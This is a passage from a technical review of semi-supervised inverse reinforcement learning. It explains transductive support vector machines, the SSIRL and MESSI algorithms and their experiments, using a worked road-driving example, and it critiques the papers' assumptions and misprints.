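3. Look for one drive marked good and one marked bad whose total loss would fall if they exchanged labels. Swap them and refit. Repeat until no such pair is left.
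4. Raise the weight of the pool by half and return to step 3, until the weight reaches its final value.

Suppose a drive marked good has a score of −0.5 and one marked bad has a score of 0.3. Their hinge losses are 1.5 and 1.3, or 2.8 in total. Swapping the two labels reduces the losses to 0.5 and 0.7, or 1.2 in total. Refitting then either lowers the objective further or leaves it unchanged. Since every swap strictly reduces the objective and the number of labellings is finite, the search must stop at each weight. It stops when no single swap would reduce the objective, but the labelling it reaches may not be the best one.

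Raising the weight on the unlabelled pool gradually is meant to avoid stopping at a poor solution. At first the pool hardly matters and the problem is almost convex. The non-convex part then grows over about 29 rounds, each starting from the previous solution. Early mistakes in the provisional labels have little effect on the boundary while they are still easy to correct.

### The class-balance constraint

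Swapping labels in pairs keeps the share of drives marked good at r. This is the class-balance constraint, and without it the method can put the whole pool on one side. In the worked example with γl = 1 and γu = 2, the boundaries at 2, 3 and 3.15 have objective values of 6.95, 2.40 and 2.37. A machine that ignores the feature and gives every drive a score of 1 has a value of only 2. All of this is hinge loss from misclassifying the labelled bad drive, since no unlabelled drive is near a boundary. Joachims reports that in text classification, putting every document in one class typically gives a wider margin than any other labelling. He takes this as a sign of a problem with the approach itself, which the constraint only works around.

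The constraint requires the user to supply r, and a wrong value causes errors. If the true good share is a, a method that marks exactly r of the pool as good must mislabel at least |r − a| of it. In the worked example, half of the labelled set is good, so the obvious guess is r = ½, which forces the boundary between 2 and 2.5. If the real groups are the ones on either side of the gap, three of the eight drives are good, and the learner accepts one bad drive. With r = 3/8 it would have made no mistakes.

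A correct share can also lead the learner to the right boundary when the cluster assumption fails. If the assessor accepts every drive from 2 upwards, five of the eight are good. With r = 5/8, the boundary must fall between 1.5 and 2, which is correct even though the gap is elsewhere. The swaps have no effect with only one feature, because the order of the scores stays the same as long as higher values count as better, so the share alone decides which drives the learner accepts.

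Chapelle and colleagues tested how much a poor guess of the share increases error on real data. They ran Joachims's procedure once with the true share and once with a share estimated from 40 or 50 labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of the pool that the procedure misclassified in each case, and the same percentage for an ordinary support vector machine trained only on the labelled examples.

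| Data | True share: labels only | True share: with pool | Estimated share: labels only | Estimated share: with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial bell curves | 8.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 14.8 | 8.1 | 23.1 | 9.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 20.7 | 15.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Spoken letters | 32.7 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Photographs of 20 objects | 24.1 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 25.3 |

When the share is estimated from the labels, the pool helps even more on the newsgroup posts but no longer helps on the digits. The digit task is ten separate problems, each distinguishing one digit from all the others. If the digits are equally common, 50 labels include about five of each on average, but the number often falls anywhere from three to seven by chance. The estimated share is then between 6% and 14% instead of 10%, and at 14% the learner has to put nearly 80 extra images in the class.

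Estimating the share of good examples from the labels is harder for trajectory learners. If every labelled trajectory comes from an expert, the estimate is 100%, which is useless. SSIRL's only negative examples are the policies it has generated, and these carry no information about the make-up of the pool. With one expert point and a growing list of generated policies, the share of good labels falls from a half in the first round to one in eleven in the tenth. Valko and colleagues ran SVMlight with default values for γl and γu. If they also let it estimate the share from the labels, by round ten it was mislabelling at least 41% of a half-expert pool.

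Methods that adjust the boundary directly, without assigning labels, usually require only that the average score over the pool equal 2r − 1. This looser constraint lets the number of good drives differ somewhat from the guess, and Chapelle and colleagues suggest that it may make the method less sensitive to a wrong r. However, their results do not show a clear benefit. A gradient-descent method misclassified 25.8% of the spoken letters when it met the exact constraint with the true share, and 48.4% when it used the looser constraint with an estimate. Using the labels alone gave an error rate of 38.4% with the same estimate.

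### Other ways to optimise the objective

Exact methods find the best labelling without trying them all. Bennett and Demiriz add a 0-or-1 variable for each unlabelled point and replace ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights. Standard integer-programming software can then find the best solution for about 50 unlabelled points. Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi's *Branch and Bound for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines* applies branch and bound to the version with ‖w‖², labelling one point at a time along the branches of a tree. The objective being minimised cannot fall as more points receive labels. If a partial labelling already has a higher value than the best complete one found so far, the search can discard everything below it.

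Piccialli, Schwiddessen and Sudoso (2023), in *Optimization meets Machine Learning*, combine this kind of search with much tighter lower bounds. For problems with up to 569 points, about ten times as many as earlier exact methods could handle, they report small gaps between the best solution found and the lower bound. Joachims says his program can process far more, around 100,000 unlabelled examples.

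A convex relaxation replaces the original problem with a similar but easier one. Instead of labels, it uses a table that records whether each pair of points has the same label (+1) or different labels (−1), and it allows values in between. The minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the true minimum, but its solution has to be rounded back to labels. If the rounded labels give an objective value close to the bound, that value must be close to the best possible. De Bie and Cristianini, who describe the method in the 2006 textbook, give a worst-case running time that grows roughly as the pool's size to the power 6.5, so doubling the pool multiplies this time by about 90. With an approximation, they can handle about a thousand unlabelled points.

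Most other methods start from an easier version of the objective and gradually make it harder, as Joachims's does:

- Deterministic annealing gives each drive a probability of being good, which starts at r for all of them. A "temperature" term rewards undecided probabilities at first, and shrinks until each drive is almost certainly good or bad.
- Gradient descent replaces the pointed hat with a smooth bump and moves the boundary directly, while the pool's weight doubles at each of ten steps. A variant called continuation keeps the weight fixed and blurs the objective instead, then sharpens it again.
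- The concave–convex procedure splits the hat loss into a convex part and a concave one, and replaces the concave part with a straight line at the current solution. In effect, each drive is pushed further towards the side it is already on.
- A version of Newton's method flattens the top of the hat, so that a drive very near the boundary pushes it neither way until more evidence arrives.

Small details of the loss can matter as much as the choice of method. On one artificial data set, the flattened hat loss reduced the error of Newton's method from 66.4% to 11%, but on handwritten digits it slightly increased the error.

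### How much local minima matter

That artificial data set consists of two interlocking crescents, easily distinguished by eye, with one labelled point in each. In tests by Chapelle and colleagues, the exact solution classified every point correctly, whereas Joachims's procedure got 68.8% wrong, which is worse than guessing. On photographs of three similar cars, the exact solution again made no errors, while the six approximate methods got between 56.6% and 61.6% wrong. Chapelle and colleagues conclude that when these machines fail on data with real clusters, it is mainly because the program has stopped at a poor local minimum.

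However, the perfect scores depended on information no learner would have. Chapelle and colleagues gave every method the true class share, and chose the width of the similarity function and the value of C using the true labels of the whole pool. Across their seven data sets, a lower objective tended to go with a lower error, but the rank correlation was between 0.17 and 0.67. The continuation method was one of the two best at minimising the objective, but it misclassified 59.8% of the spoken letters.

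Piccialli and colleagues, however, found that even the global optimum was not reliably accurate, so they added a balance constraint. This is compatible with the perfect scores, which came from runs that had the correct class share, because their finding concerns the objective without any constraint on that share. Without such a constraint, the exact solution may put every point on the same side of the boundary.

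Bennett and Demiriz compared their exact method with a support vector machine trained only on the labelled examples. They used ten ordinary benchmark data sets and reported significant improvements on three. Judging by their p-values, only one improvement was significant at the usual 5% level, on a sonar task where the error fell from 28.1% to 21.9%. They found no significant harm. But about 187 of the 208 sonar examples had labels, so these tests provide little evidence about learning from a handful of demonstrations.

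Joachims's results with text are closer to that situation. With 17 labelled news articles and up to 3,299 unlabelled ones, his procedure did much better than training on the labelled articles alone, and the advantage grew with the number of unlabelled articles. He attributes this to words occurring together. If the one labelled article about cooking mentions salt but not basil, the unlabelled articles can still show that the two words tend to appear together. Elsewhere he cites gains in recognising gene promoters and a significant loss in predicting protein function.

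These methods do worse when a class consists of several separate groups. Joachims's procedure reduced the error from 5.3% to 2.9% when telling one handwritten digit from another, but only from 17.7% to 16.1% when telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, although those two classes were about the same size. Non-expert drives probably form several groups too, and the methods could wrongly place the boundary in any gap between those groups.

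Changing how the learner measures distance can help. Chapelle and colleagues combined Joachims's procedure with a similarity measure built from a graph that links neighbouring points, so that points along the same crescent count as close even if they are far apart in a straight line. This cut the error from 68.8% to 5.1% on the crescents and from 56.7% to 17.9% on the three cars, but raised it from 30.0% to 46.5% on the spoken letters.

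A boundary fitted to one pool also has to work on trajectories outside it. In 420 comparisons, Chapelle and colleagues found no significant difference between the error on the pool and the error on fresh points from the same source. When they chose test points that were spread out in a different direction from the pool, the error on those points rose with the size of the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning is vulnerable to this problem because its planner produces trajectories unlike any recording.

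## Learning a policy from the separating boundary

The weights w that define a linear boundary can also serve as the weights of a reward function, because in both roles they assign a score w·μ to the feature expectations μ. The max-margin method of Abbeel and Ng already relies on this. Valko and colleagues keep their loop and change only the classifier, which becomes a semi-supervised support vector machine. The resulting algorithm, SSIRL, works as follows:

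1. Average the discounted features of the expert trajectories to estimate her feature expectations μ_E. Label this point +1.
2. Do the same for each driver in the pool, which gives one unlabelled point μᵤ per driver.
3. Pick a random policy, compute its feature expectations and label them −1.
4. Find the weights w that minimise the objective below.
5. Divide w by its length.
6. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), label its feature expectations −1 and add it to the list of generated policies.
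7. Measure the margin t by which the expert outscores the policies on the list under w. Stop if t is no larger than ε, and otherwise return to step 4.

The objective in step 4 is

max(1 − w·μ_E, 0) + Σⱼ max(1 + w·μⱼ, 0) + γl‖w‖² + γu Σᵤ max(1 − |w·μᵤ|, 0)

The first two terms are the hinge losses of the expert and of the generated policies μⱼ. The last term is the hat loss of the drivers in the pool.

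Step 2 requires knowing which recordings come from the same driver. Without this information, each recording becomes a separate point. Averaging several recordings reduces the noise, but a driver who is careful on some days and reckless on others will end up between the two groups. Dividing w by its length makes the margins comparable from one round to the next. It doesn't change the best policy, since it only rescales the reward.

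The pool can help most in the first round, when the only labelled points are the expert and a random policy. In a diagram by Valko and colleagues, the expert is at the lower left and the random policy at the upper right. The two labels alone give a slanted boundary halfway between them. The pool forms one group on the left and another on the right, and a boundary that avoids both is nearly vertical, close to the true one.

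Something similar could happen on the example road. The widest-margin boundary between the expert (1.9, 0) and the tailgater (2.71, 1.9) has weights (−0.39, −0.92), which wrongly penalise the right lane. Suppose the pool includes a driver at (0, 1.9), who avoids the right lane but tailgates for the first two moments. This point lies almost exactly on the boundary. A boundary that depends only on tailgating would be 0.95 away from it, with a only slightly narrower margin (1.9 instead of 2.07). Its weights are (0, −1), so the car would still never tailgate but would have no reason to avoid the right lane.

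### The missing offset

Valko and colleagues' simplified objective omits the offset b from the usual score w·x + b, so the boundary has to pass through the point where every feature is zero.

This can make a good driver impossible to classify. Suppose the only features are collisions and tailgating. An expert who does neither has feature expectations (0, 0), so her score is 0 whatever the weights are. Her hinge loss is always 1, and so is the hat loss of every equally careful driver in the pool. Because these losses are constant, none of these drivers affects w.

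Leaving out the offset can also reverse the sign of a weight. On the example road, the expert's only non-zero feature is time in the right lane, so her score can be positive only if the lane weight is positive. If γl is small, the first round gives normalised weights of (0.38, −0.92), compared with (−0.39, −0.92) with an offset. The planner then keeps the car in the right lane without tailgating, which is worth 1.08 under the true weights. With an offset, the first policy avoids the right lane and is worth 0. This improvement is luck, because the learner without an offset tends to reward whatever the expert does, whereas with one it rewards what she does more of than the generated policies do. If she had used the right lane only because roadworks forced her to, the positive weight would have been a mistake.

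The planner never uses the offset b. In a task with no end, adding the same constant to every state's reward changes the value of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. The offset therefore affects the policy only by changing which w the classifier finds. It has no effect in the original max-margin method, where the margin is the expert's score minus a policy's score and b cancels. It does affect the hat loss, which depends on how far each score is from zero.

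The omission probably mattered little in the experiments Valko and colleagues published. Each state in their grids has exactly one active feature, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the features of an unending trajectory always add up to 100. Adding b/100 to every weight therefore has the same effect as an offset of b. The program they used may have fitted an offset anyway, since that is the default setting in its manual, *SVMlight* (Joachims, 1999), but they do not mention this setting.

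### Why the pool stays out of the mixture and the stopping rule

Like the original method, SSIRL ends by mixing the generated policies so that their average feature expectations come as close as possible to the expert's. Valko and colleagues mix only policies the planner produced, because the car needs a policy it can follow. A driver in the pool may be much closer to the expert than any generated policy, but the learner has only his recordings, which don't show what he would do in states he didn't pass through.

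They exclude the pool from the stopping rule for a related reason. If the margin included unlabelled drivers, a single driver within ε of the expert could end the loop before it had generated a useful policy. This would have been a real risk in their experiments, where half of the pool came from expert-like behaviour.

The pool can therefore affect the result only through the weights in step 4, which determine the policies that SSIRL adds to the list. A driver who behaves perfectly but does not change w contributes nothing. Even a change in w may have no effect. On the example road, where the car can choose its lane and gap freely, the best policy depends only on the signs of the two weights.

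SSIRL's stopping rule does not guarantee a good mixture of policies. In the original method, w is the vector that gives the widest possible margin, so a small margin means that no reward of the allowed size separates the expert from the list by more than ε. This guarantees a good mixture. SSIRL chooses w partly to suit the pool, so a small margin under that w does not rule out a much larger one under another. Valko and colleagues describe normalising w as preserving the properties of the original method, but normalising alone does not restore the guarantee. Running the original margin test on SSIRL's list of policies would restore it.

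The printed algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. It computes the margin after adding the newest policy, which has the highest possible score under the current w. Apart from sampling error, the expert cannot outscore that policy, so the loop would stop after one round. On the example road, with the weights (0.38, −0.92), the margin would be −0.31. Presumably the algorithm should compare the expert only with the earlier policies, as Abbeel and Ng do. The mistake does not affect the reported results, which come from fixed numbers of rounds.

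### The grid experiments

Valko and colleagues adapted a test from Abbeel and Ng in which an agent moves around a 64 × 64 grid. The grid is divided into 64 macrocells of 8 × 8 squares, each with one feature. The agent can move in four directions. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the agent takes a different action at random. The discount factor is 0.99. Only a few macrocells carry a reward, and the experimenters drew these rewards at random for each simulation.

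The expert followed the best policy for the true reward. Half of the simulated trajectories in each pool came from this same policy, and the other half came from the best policy for a second random reward. Each pool therefore contained the behaviour of only two policies, and its good share was exactly one half. The paper describes this as a way to simulate the cluster assumption. The experiment could test whether SSIRL works when there are two groups, but not whether real recordings form such groups.

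After ten rounds, SSIRL's mixture did better under the true reward than the labelled-only baseline, on average over ten simulations. The graph shows results for pools of two to eight unlabelled trajectories on a vertical axis from 0.12 to 0.15, so the improvement was at most 25%. According to the text, the improvement levelled off after six "iterations", but the horizontal axis shows the number of unlabelled trajectories, and every result comes from the tenth round.

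Part of this gain may have come from having more samples of the expert. Because moves often fail, one recording of a good policy can give a poor estimate of its feature expectations. The expert half of the pool consists of further recordings of the same policy, and the paper notes that SSIRL can help with such sampling errors. It does not report how well the original method would have done if given those recordings with their labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of their value SSIRL captured.

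### Two destinations

The second task uses the same kind of grid but looks more like navigation. The agent starts on the left, and a river with one bridge separates it from two places, A and B, in the corners on the right. The true reward is 0.01 in A's macrocell, −0.005 in the river, and zero everywhere else, including the bridge. The expert demonstrates a route from the start to A.

Half of the pool is again good behaviour, in this case routes from the start to A. The other half are routes to B in one version of the experiment and routes from A back to the start in the other. Valko and colleagues expected each set of routes to form its own group, even though all the routes cross the bridge.

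The return journeys are an odd choice as examples of bad behaviour. The features record which macrocells the agent visits but not its direction of travel, so a return journey differs from the outward one mainly in when it visits each place. After 100 steps, discounting reduces a visit's weight to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight at the start. If the outward recordings stop soon after they reach A, a return journey, which starts at A, could have a higher value under the true reward.

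| Other half of the pool | Unlabelled trajectories | Vertical range of the graph | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the start to B | 10 to 40 | 0.00478 to 0.00496 | 3.8% |
| Routes from A to the start | 10 to 25 | 0.00515 to 0.00560 | 8.7% |

The graphs show how both methods performed after five rounds, and the last column gives the width of each range as a percentage of its lower end. According to the paper, SSIRL did better in both versions, typically by more when the pool was larger. In the version with two destinations, however, the vertical axis spans less than 4%, so the methods must differ by less than that.

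The labelled-only baseline helps show how much noise there was. It doesn't use the pool, so it should perform about the same in both graphs, but it scored at most 0.00496 in one and at least 0.00515 in the other. This difference of at least 0.00019 is larger than the full height of the first graph, 0.00018. Either the averages varied a great deal from one set of simulations to another, or the two versions differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

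The paper attributes small fluctuations in the baseline to running ten new simulations for each pool size. Both methods received the same noisy demonstrations in each simulation, so the comparison between them is fairer than those fluctuations suggest. Still, an improvement of under 4% in a task designed to suit the method is weak evidence that it would be useful elsewhere.

### Beating the expert and falling back

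Valko and colleagues tracked both methods round by round in one run on the random grid with ten unlabelled trajectories. The original method matched the expert's feature expectations within a few rounds. SSIRL's mixture did better than the expert at first, but its performance fell after the fifth round.

In this experiment the expert's policy was optimal for the true reward, so no policy could beat it on average. SSIRL can be "better than the expert" only in the sense of beating her recorded performance, which may be below that average because some of her moves happened to fail. The original method's target is the average of her recordings, so it copies the effects of these failures as well as her skill. The other expert recordings in the pool contained different failures, which may explain how SSIRL found a policy closer to the optimum.

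Valko and colleagues attribute the later decline to the growing number of generated policies, which eventually outweigh the pool. This surely explains part of the decline, because each round adds another labelled point while the pool stays the same size.

The way SSIRL forms the final mixture would cause a decline even if the pool kept all its influence over w. SSIRL chooses the mixture only to match the expert's recorded feature expectations. When the list of policies is short, there may be no close match, and the nearest mixture may happen to be better than her recordings. As the list grows, a closer match becomes possible and the advantage disappears. But the good policies found in early rounds stay on the list, so a person who inspected it, as Abbeel and Ng suggest, could still choose one of them.

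SVMlight's default settings may also have contributed. They set the fraction of trajectories to mark as good from the labelled points, where that fraction shrinks as generated policies accumulate. By the sixth round, the program would mark only one or two of the ten trajectories as good, although five were good.

The learner cannot detect the decline because it has no access to the true reward. The original stopping rule doesn't help either, because the match with the expert keeps improving as performance falls. In a poster on SSIRL, *Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2012) listed the need for a stopping criterion among the algorithm's disadvantages, since it converges to the labelled-only method. Three years later, Audiffren and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether anyone could design a good criterion.

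### Every generated policy counts as bad

Audiffren and colleagues also identified a deeper fault. SSIRL labels every policy it generates −1, even though the loop is meant to generate policies that resemble the expert's. As the policies improve, they move from the bad group into the good one but keep their −1 labels. Even if the recordings originally formed two clean groups, the good group then contains points labelled bad, which undermines the cluster assumption.

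The same labels do little harm in the original method, because −1 means only that the policy is already on the list and that the next reward should score the expert higher than that policy. When no such reward exists, the method has succeeded and stops. A semi-supervised classifier also spreads each label to nearby points, so labelling a good policy as bad can cause good drivers in the pool to be labelled bad too.

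This can happen quickly on the example road. Suppose the pool has two more drives by the expert and two by the tailgater, with γu = 1 and γl very small.

| Round | Normalised weights (right lane, tailgating) | New policy | Closest mixture to the expert | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.38, −0.92) | stay in the right lane, never tailgate | the new policy on every drive | 1.08 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | avoid the right lane | right lane on 70% of drives, avoid it on 30% | 0.76 |

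The first policy is better than the expert, whose drive has a value of 0.76, but in the second round the learner treats it as an example of bad driving. Neither driver tailgates, so without an offset their scores always have the same sign. If both scores were positive, the policy labelled bad would add at least 2.43 to the hinge loss. If both are negative, the expert adds only 2, so the learner classifies the expert as a bad driver.

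Her two unlabelled drives make matters worse. The hat loss treats the good and bad sides of the boundary alike. Adding the pool lowers the expert's score before normalisation from −0.70 to −1, because the learner also moves her other two drives out of the margin. The planner now avoids the right lane and is indifferent to tailgating. If it happens to keep its distance, the mixture matches the expert exactly and the value falls from 1.08 to 0.76.

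An offset would keep the expert on the good side by putting the boundary between her and the new policy. But the normalised weights would still be (−1, 0), so the next policy would be the same. If the pool also included good drivers whose time in the right lane fell between those two points, the boundary would have to split them or put them all on one side. The hinge loss favours the bad side more with each round. If ten generated policies are almost identical to the expert, classifying all eleven as good gives a hinge loss of about 20, whereas classifying all eleven as bad gives about 2.

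A class-balance constraint would limit this, but the printed objective does not include one.

Audiffren and colleagues write that the separation SSIRL relies on never holds as new policies appear. That seems too strong for the first few rounds, when the generated policies may still be far from the expert's, but it fits the run described above, in which the advantage appeared early and then faded.

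The same problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier (the discriminator) to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as a reward. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) calls the learner's successful attempts false negatives, because the discriminator trains on them as examples of failure. When the learner becomes as good as the expert, the discriminator can tell them apart only by irrelevant quirks in the expert's recordings, and a successful attempt may receive as low a reward as a failed one.

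*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) proposes treating the learner's own attempts as unlabelled, because they include both successes and failures. In SSIRL, this would mean moving the generated policies into the unlabelled pool. The expert would then be the only labelled point, so the learner would need a separate estimate of how much of the pool is good to avoid putting everything on the expert's side of the boundary.

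### Fewer calls to the planner

Valko and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits in the original paper. Citing Singh and colleagues, they wrote that the trajectories have to satisfy the cluster assumption and that otherwise the pool may not help at all, but they did not discuss whether it could do harm. They also listed as limits the linear reward, the mixture of policies and the need for another stopping criterion that could detect when SSIRL was outperforming the expert.

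The remaining benefit is a better policy from a small number of calls to the planner. In each round, the planner must solve the whole decision problem for a new reward, which can be slow when there are many states. For 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound is about 41,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In practice the method needs far fewer, and Abbeel and Ng used 30 in their driving experiments. Even so, reaching a good policy in five rounds instead of ten would halve the planning time.

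Although they call SSIRL a proof of concept rather than an actual algorithm, Audiffren and colleagues still credit it with this saving. Their evidence is indirect. They compared the two methods' performance after the same number of rounds, but did not count how many calls each method needed to reach a given level. In the one run shown round by round, the original method also converged quickly. They did not report how much extra time SSIRL spends on its harder, non-convex classification step, and that time matters most when the planner is fast.

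The saving is also easier to use when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. If planning takes so much computation that the user can make only five calls, the lack of a stopping rule matters less, and the loop ends before the generated policies have had much time to outweigh the pool. If the user can make more calls, they have to guess when to stop.

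## Using similarity between trajectories instead of two classes

Many of SSIRL's problems arise because it has to place every driver and every generated policy in one of two classes. Audiffren and colleagues dropped the classes in their 2015 algorithm MESSI, which instead favours rewards that give similar trajectories similar scores. They built it on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from expert trajectories alone. They note that this method would have no obvious use for even a reliable "non-expert" label.

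### Choosing among the policies that match the expert

Many ways of driving have the same feature expectations, and the max-margin method stops at whichever match it finds. On the example road, that match was a mixture of always using the right lane and never using it.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the expert and is otherwise as spread out as possible (the one with the highest entropy). It expresses no preference between trajectories beyond what the match requires. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

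P(ζ | w) = exp(w·μ(ζ)) / Z(w)

where ζ is a trajectory, μ(ζ) holds its feature counts, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. This is the choice model of Jeon and colleagues with the reliability β absorbed into the weights.

In the example, a lane weight of 0.94 gives a 72% chance of being in the right lane at the first moment, 70% at the second and 68% at the third. The discounted total is again 1.9, but the drives are quite different from those of the max-margin mixture:

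| Lane at the three moments | Max-margin mixture | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 70% | 34% |
| right, right, left (the expert's drive) | 0% | 16% |
| left, left, left | 30% | 3% |
| the five other patterns | 0% | 47% |

The expert never tailgates, but the model gives every possible drive some probability. No finite weight on tailgating can therefore give an exact match, and the fitted weight keeps falling towards minus infinity.

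We fit w by making the expert trajectories as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-probability, per expert trajectory, is μ_E − μ_w, the expert's average feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. Each gradient step therefore raises the weights of features that occur more often in the expert's trajectories than under the model. Ziebart and colleagues compute μ_w without listing every trajectory, since four choices at each of 20 moments allow about a trillion drives. They work backwards from the end to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the policy visits each state.

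They started with about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 75.3% for a max-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. They fitted one reward to all the drivers together, which amounts to treating every retained trip as an expert demonstration.

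When actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula is only an approximation, and it assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. Audiffren and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to almost deterministic problems. On their poster, they say they kept the original version because it needs less computation than a later one for random outcomes.

### The pairwise penalty

MESSI subtracts a penalty from the log-probability L(w) of the expert trajectories and maximises

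L(w) − λR(w), with R(w) = 1/(2(l+u)) · Σ s(ζ, ζ′) · (w·μ(ζ) − w·μ(ζ′))²

The sum covers every ordered pair drawn from the l expert and u unlabelled trajectories together. The function s(ζ, ζ′) measures how similar two trajectories are, and the squared term is the difference between their rewards. A pair adds a lot to the penalty only if the two trajectories are fairly similar and their rewards are far apart. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the demonstrations.

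Their general-purpose similarity is s = exp(−‖μ(ζ) − μ(ζ′)‖²/2σ), which is 1 for identical feature counts and falls towards 0 as the counts grow further apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose the expert is at (1.9, 0), the tailgater is at (2.71, 1.9), and a third driver, who stays in the right lane without tailgating, is at (2.71, 0). The expert and the third driver are 0.81 apart, so with σ = 1 their similarity is exp(−0.81²/2) = 0.72. With w = (1, −1), their rewards are 1.9 and 2.71, so the pair contributes 0.72 × 0.81² = 0.47 to the sum.

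| Pair | Similarity | Reward difference | Contribution with σ = 1 | Contribution with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and third driver | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Expert and tailgater | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
| Third driver and tailgater | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.59 | 0.003 |

With σ = 1, two drives that are not very similar contribute most to the penalty because their rewards are so far apart. Their rewards differ only because of tailgating, so the penalty would weaken a distinction the learner should keep. With σ = 0.25, only the first pair matters, and the penalty acts almost entirely on the lane weight because those two drives differ only in the lane feature.

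The bandwidth determines how MESSI relates to the cluster assumption. With a narrow bandwidth, rewards can differ freely between distant groups but only a little within a group. With a very wide bandwidth, every similarity is close to 1 and the penalty becomes (l+u) times the variance of the reward over all the trajectories. It would then most strongly penalise rewards that depend on whatever distinguishes the groups most clearly.

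The penalty treats both trajectories in a pair alike and does not depend on which ones are the expert's. It can only reduce differences in reward. The demonstrations determine which kind of behaviour earns more.

### The update rule

The penalty's gradient is a vector with one entry per feature. Writing d = μ(ζ) − μ(ζ′) for the difference between two trajectories, the derivative of (w·d)² is 2(w·d)d. The 2 cancels the one in the definition of R, so a step uphill on the whole objective is

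w ← w + (μ_E − μ_w) − λ/(l+u) · Σ s(ζ, ζ′)(w·d)d

This uses the average gradient per expert trajectory, as MESSI does. Audiffren and colleagues print a different final term, with a plus sign and the squared number (w·d)² where the vector (w·d)d should be. This is apparently a misprint, although the formula is the same in the 2015 paper, the version posted in April 2026 and the poster. As printed, the term would add the same non-negative number to every weight, including the one for collisions.

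In the example, the gradient of R is (0.25, −0.56). With λ = 0.1, and ignoring the demonstrations, the correct step changes w from (1, −1) to (0.98, −0.94), bringing both weights closer to zero. The printed rule would give (1.08, −0.92), raising the lane weight, which widens the reward difference between the two most similar drives. A program that followed it would be unlikely to produce the gains the paper reports.

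The full algorithm is:

1. Compute the discounted feature counts of every trajectory, and average those of the expert trajectories to get μ_E.
2. Start from random weights w.
3. Compute the policy for w with the backward pass, and its expected feature counts μ_w with the forward pass.
4. Update w.
5. If any weight is larger in size than a limit w_max, scale the whole vector down until the largest one equals w_max.
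6. Return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

The limit in step 5 prevents the runaway weights seen with tailgating, which would cause numerical errors when the program takes exponentials. Scaling the whole vector keeps the ratios between the weights, so it changes how consistently the policy follows its preferences but not the preferences themselves. Audiffren and colleagues also scale the features so that discounted counts lie between 0 and 1. Their default limit of 500 is high for that scale. If one feature has a weight of 500, a difference of 0.01 in its count makes one trajectory about 150 times as likely as another.

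They set λ to λ₀/w_max, with λ₀ = 0.05 by default. The penalty's gradient is proportional to the weights, so dividing by the limit w_max gives the penalty the same strength at that limit, whatever value the user chooses.

MESSI avoids the local minima that make semi-supervised support vector machines hard to fit. For deterministic problems, the log-probability L has a single peak, and subtracting the penalty cannot create another because the penalty is a sum of squares and therefore convex.

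### The highway experiment

The main test is a simulated drive along a busy four-lane highway. The car can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The four features record collisions, leaving the road, being in the two left lanes and being in the two right lanes. The true reward heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road but does not favour left or right lanes. The learner receives one expert trajectory, which has no collisions, stays on the road and keeps to the left lanes throughout.

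A learner with only that recording can't tell that the left lanes are incidental. Maximum likelihood makes the mistake more likely because it tends to give more reward to whatever a demonstrator does often, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method keeps a constant error even when the demonstrators are, on average, arbitrarily close to optimal. Their method avoids this, but it requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and that limit isn't known for a pool of unknown quality.

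By default, MESSI's pool has 20 unlabelled trajectories from three kinds of driver. The first follows the expert's true reward, the second has weaker penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and the third has no penalty for collisions. If both penalties are weaker by the same factor, the second kind are near-experts, because smaller weights have the same effect as a lower β.

| Pool | One half | Other half | Result against the labelled-only baseline |
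|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true reward | weaker penalties | better |
| 2 | true reward | no penalty for collisions | better |
| 3 | weaker penalties | no penalty for collisions | worse |

The score is minus the expected number of collisions and departures from the road, averaged over 50 runs. Audiffren and colleagues also varied the share of good trajectories in the first two pools, and found that MESSI beat the baseline once that share reached about 0.15, or three trajectories out of 20. Below that level MESSI could do worse, though they describe the loss as often negligible. The graph for the first pool covers scores from −5 to −1, so it can't show a difference of more than four incidents.

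The third pool has a good share of zero, although half of its drivers may be near-experts. Any explanation must also account for why the second pool differs, since collisions probably varied at least as much there. If the similarity is local, there is a fairly simple explanation. The second pool contains careful drives close to the expert's that differ from hers mainly in lane, so the penalty would reduce the unwanted preference for the left. In the third pool, the nearest drives also differ in how often they crash, so the penalty would weaken the aversion to collisions too.

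It is less clear that the similarity was local. The experiment used σ = 5. If Audiffren and colleagues computed the similarity from feature counts scaled to between 0 and 1, no two drives could have a similarity below exp(−4/10), or 0.67. The penalty would then have been close to the variance of the reward, and the second pool should have caused trouble. Unscaled counts would have made the similarity more local. They do not state which counts they used for this step.

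### More trajectories and a heavier penalty

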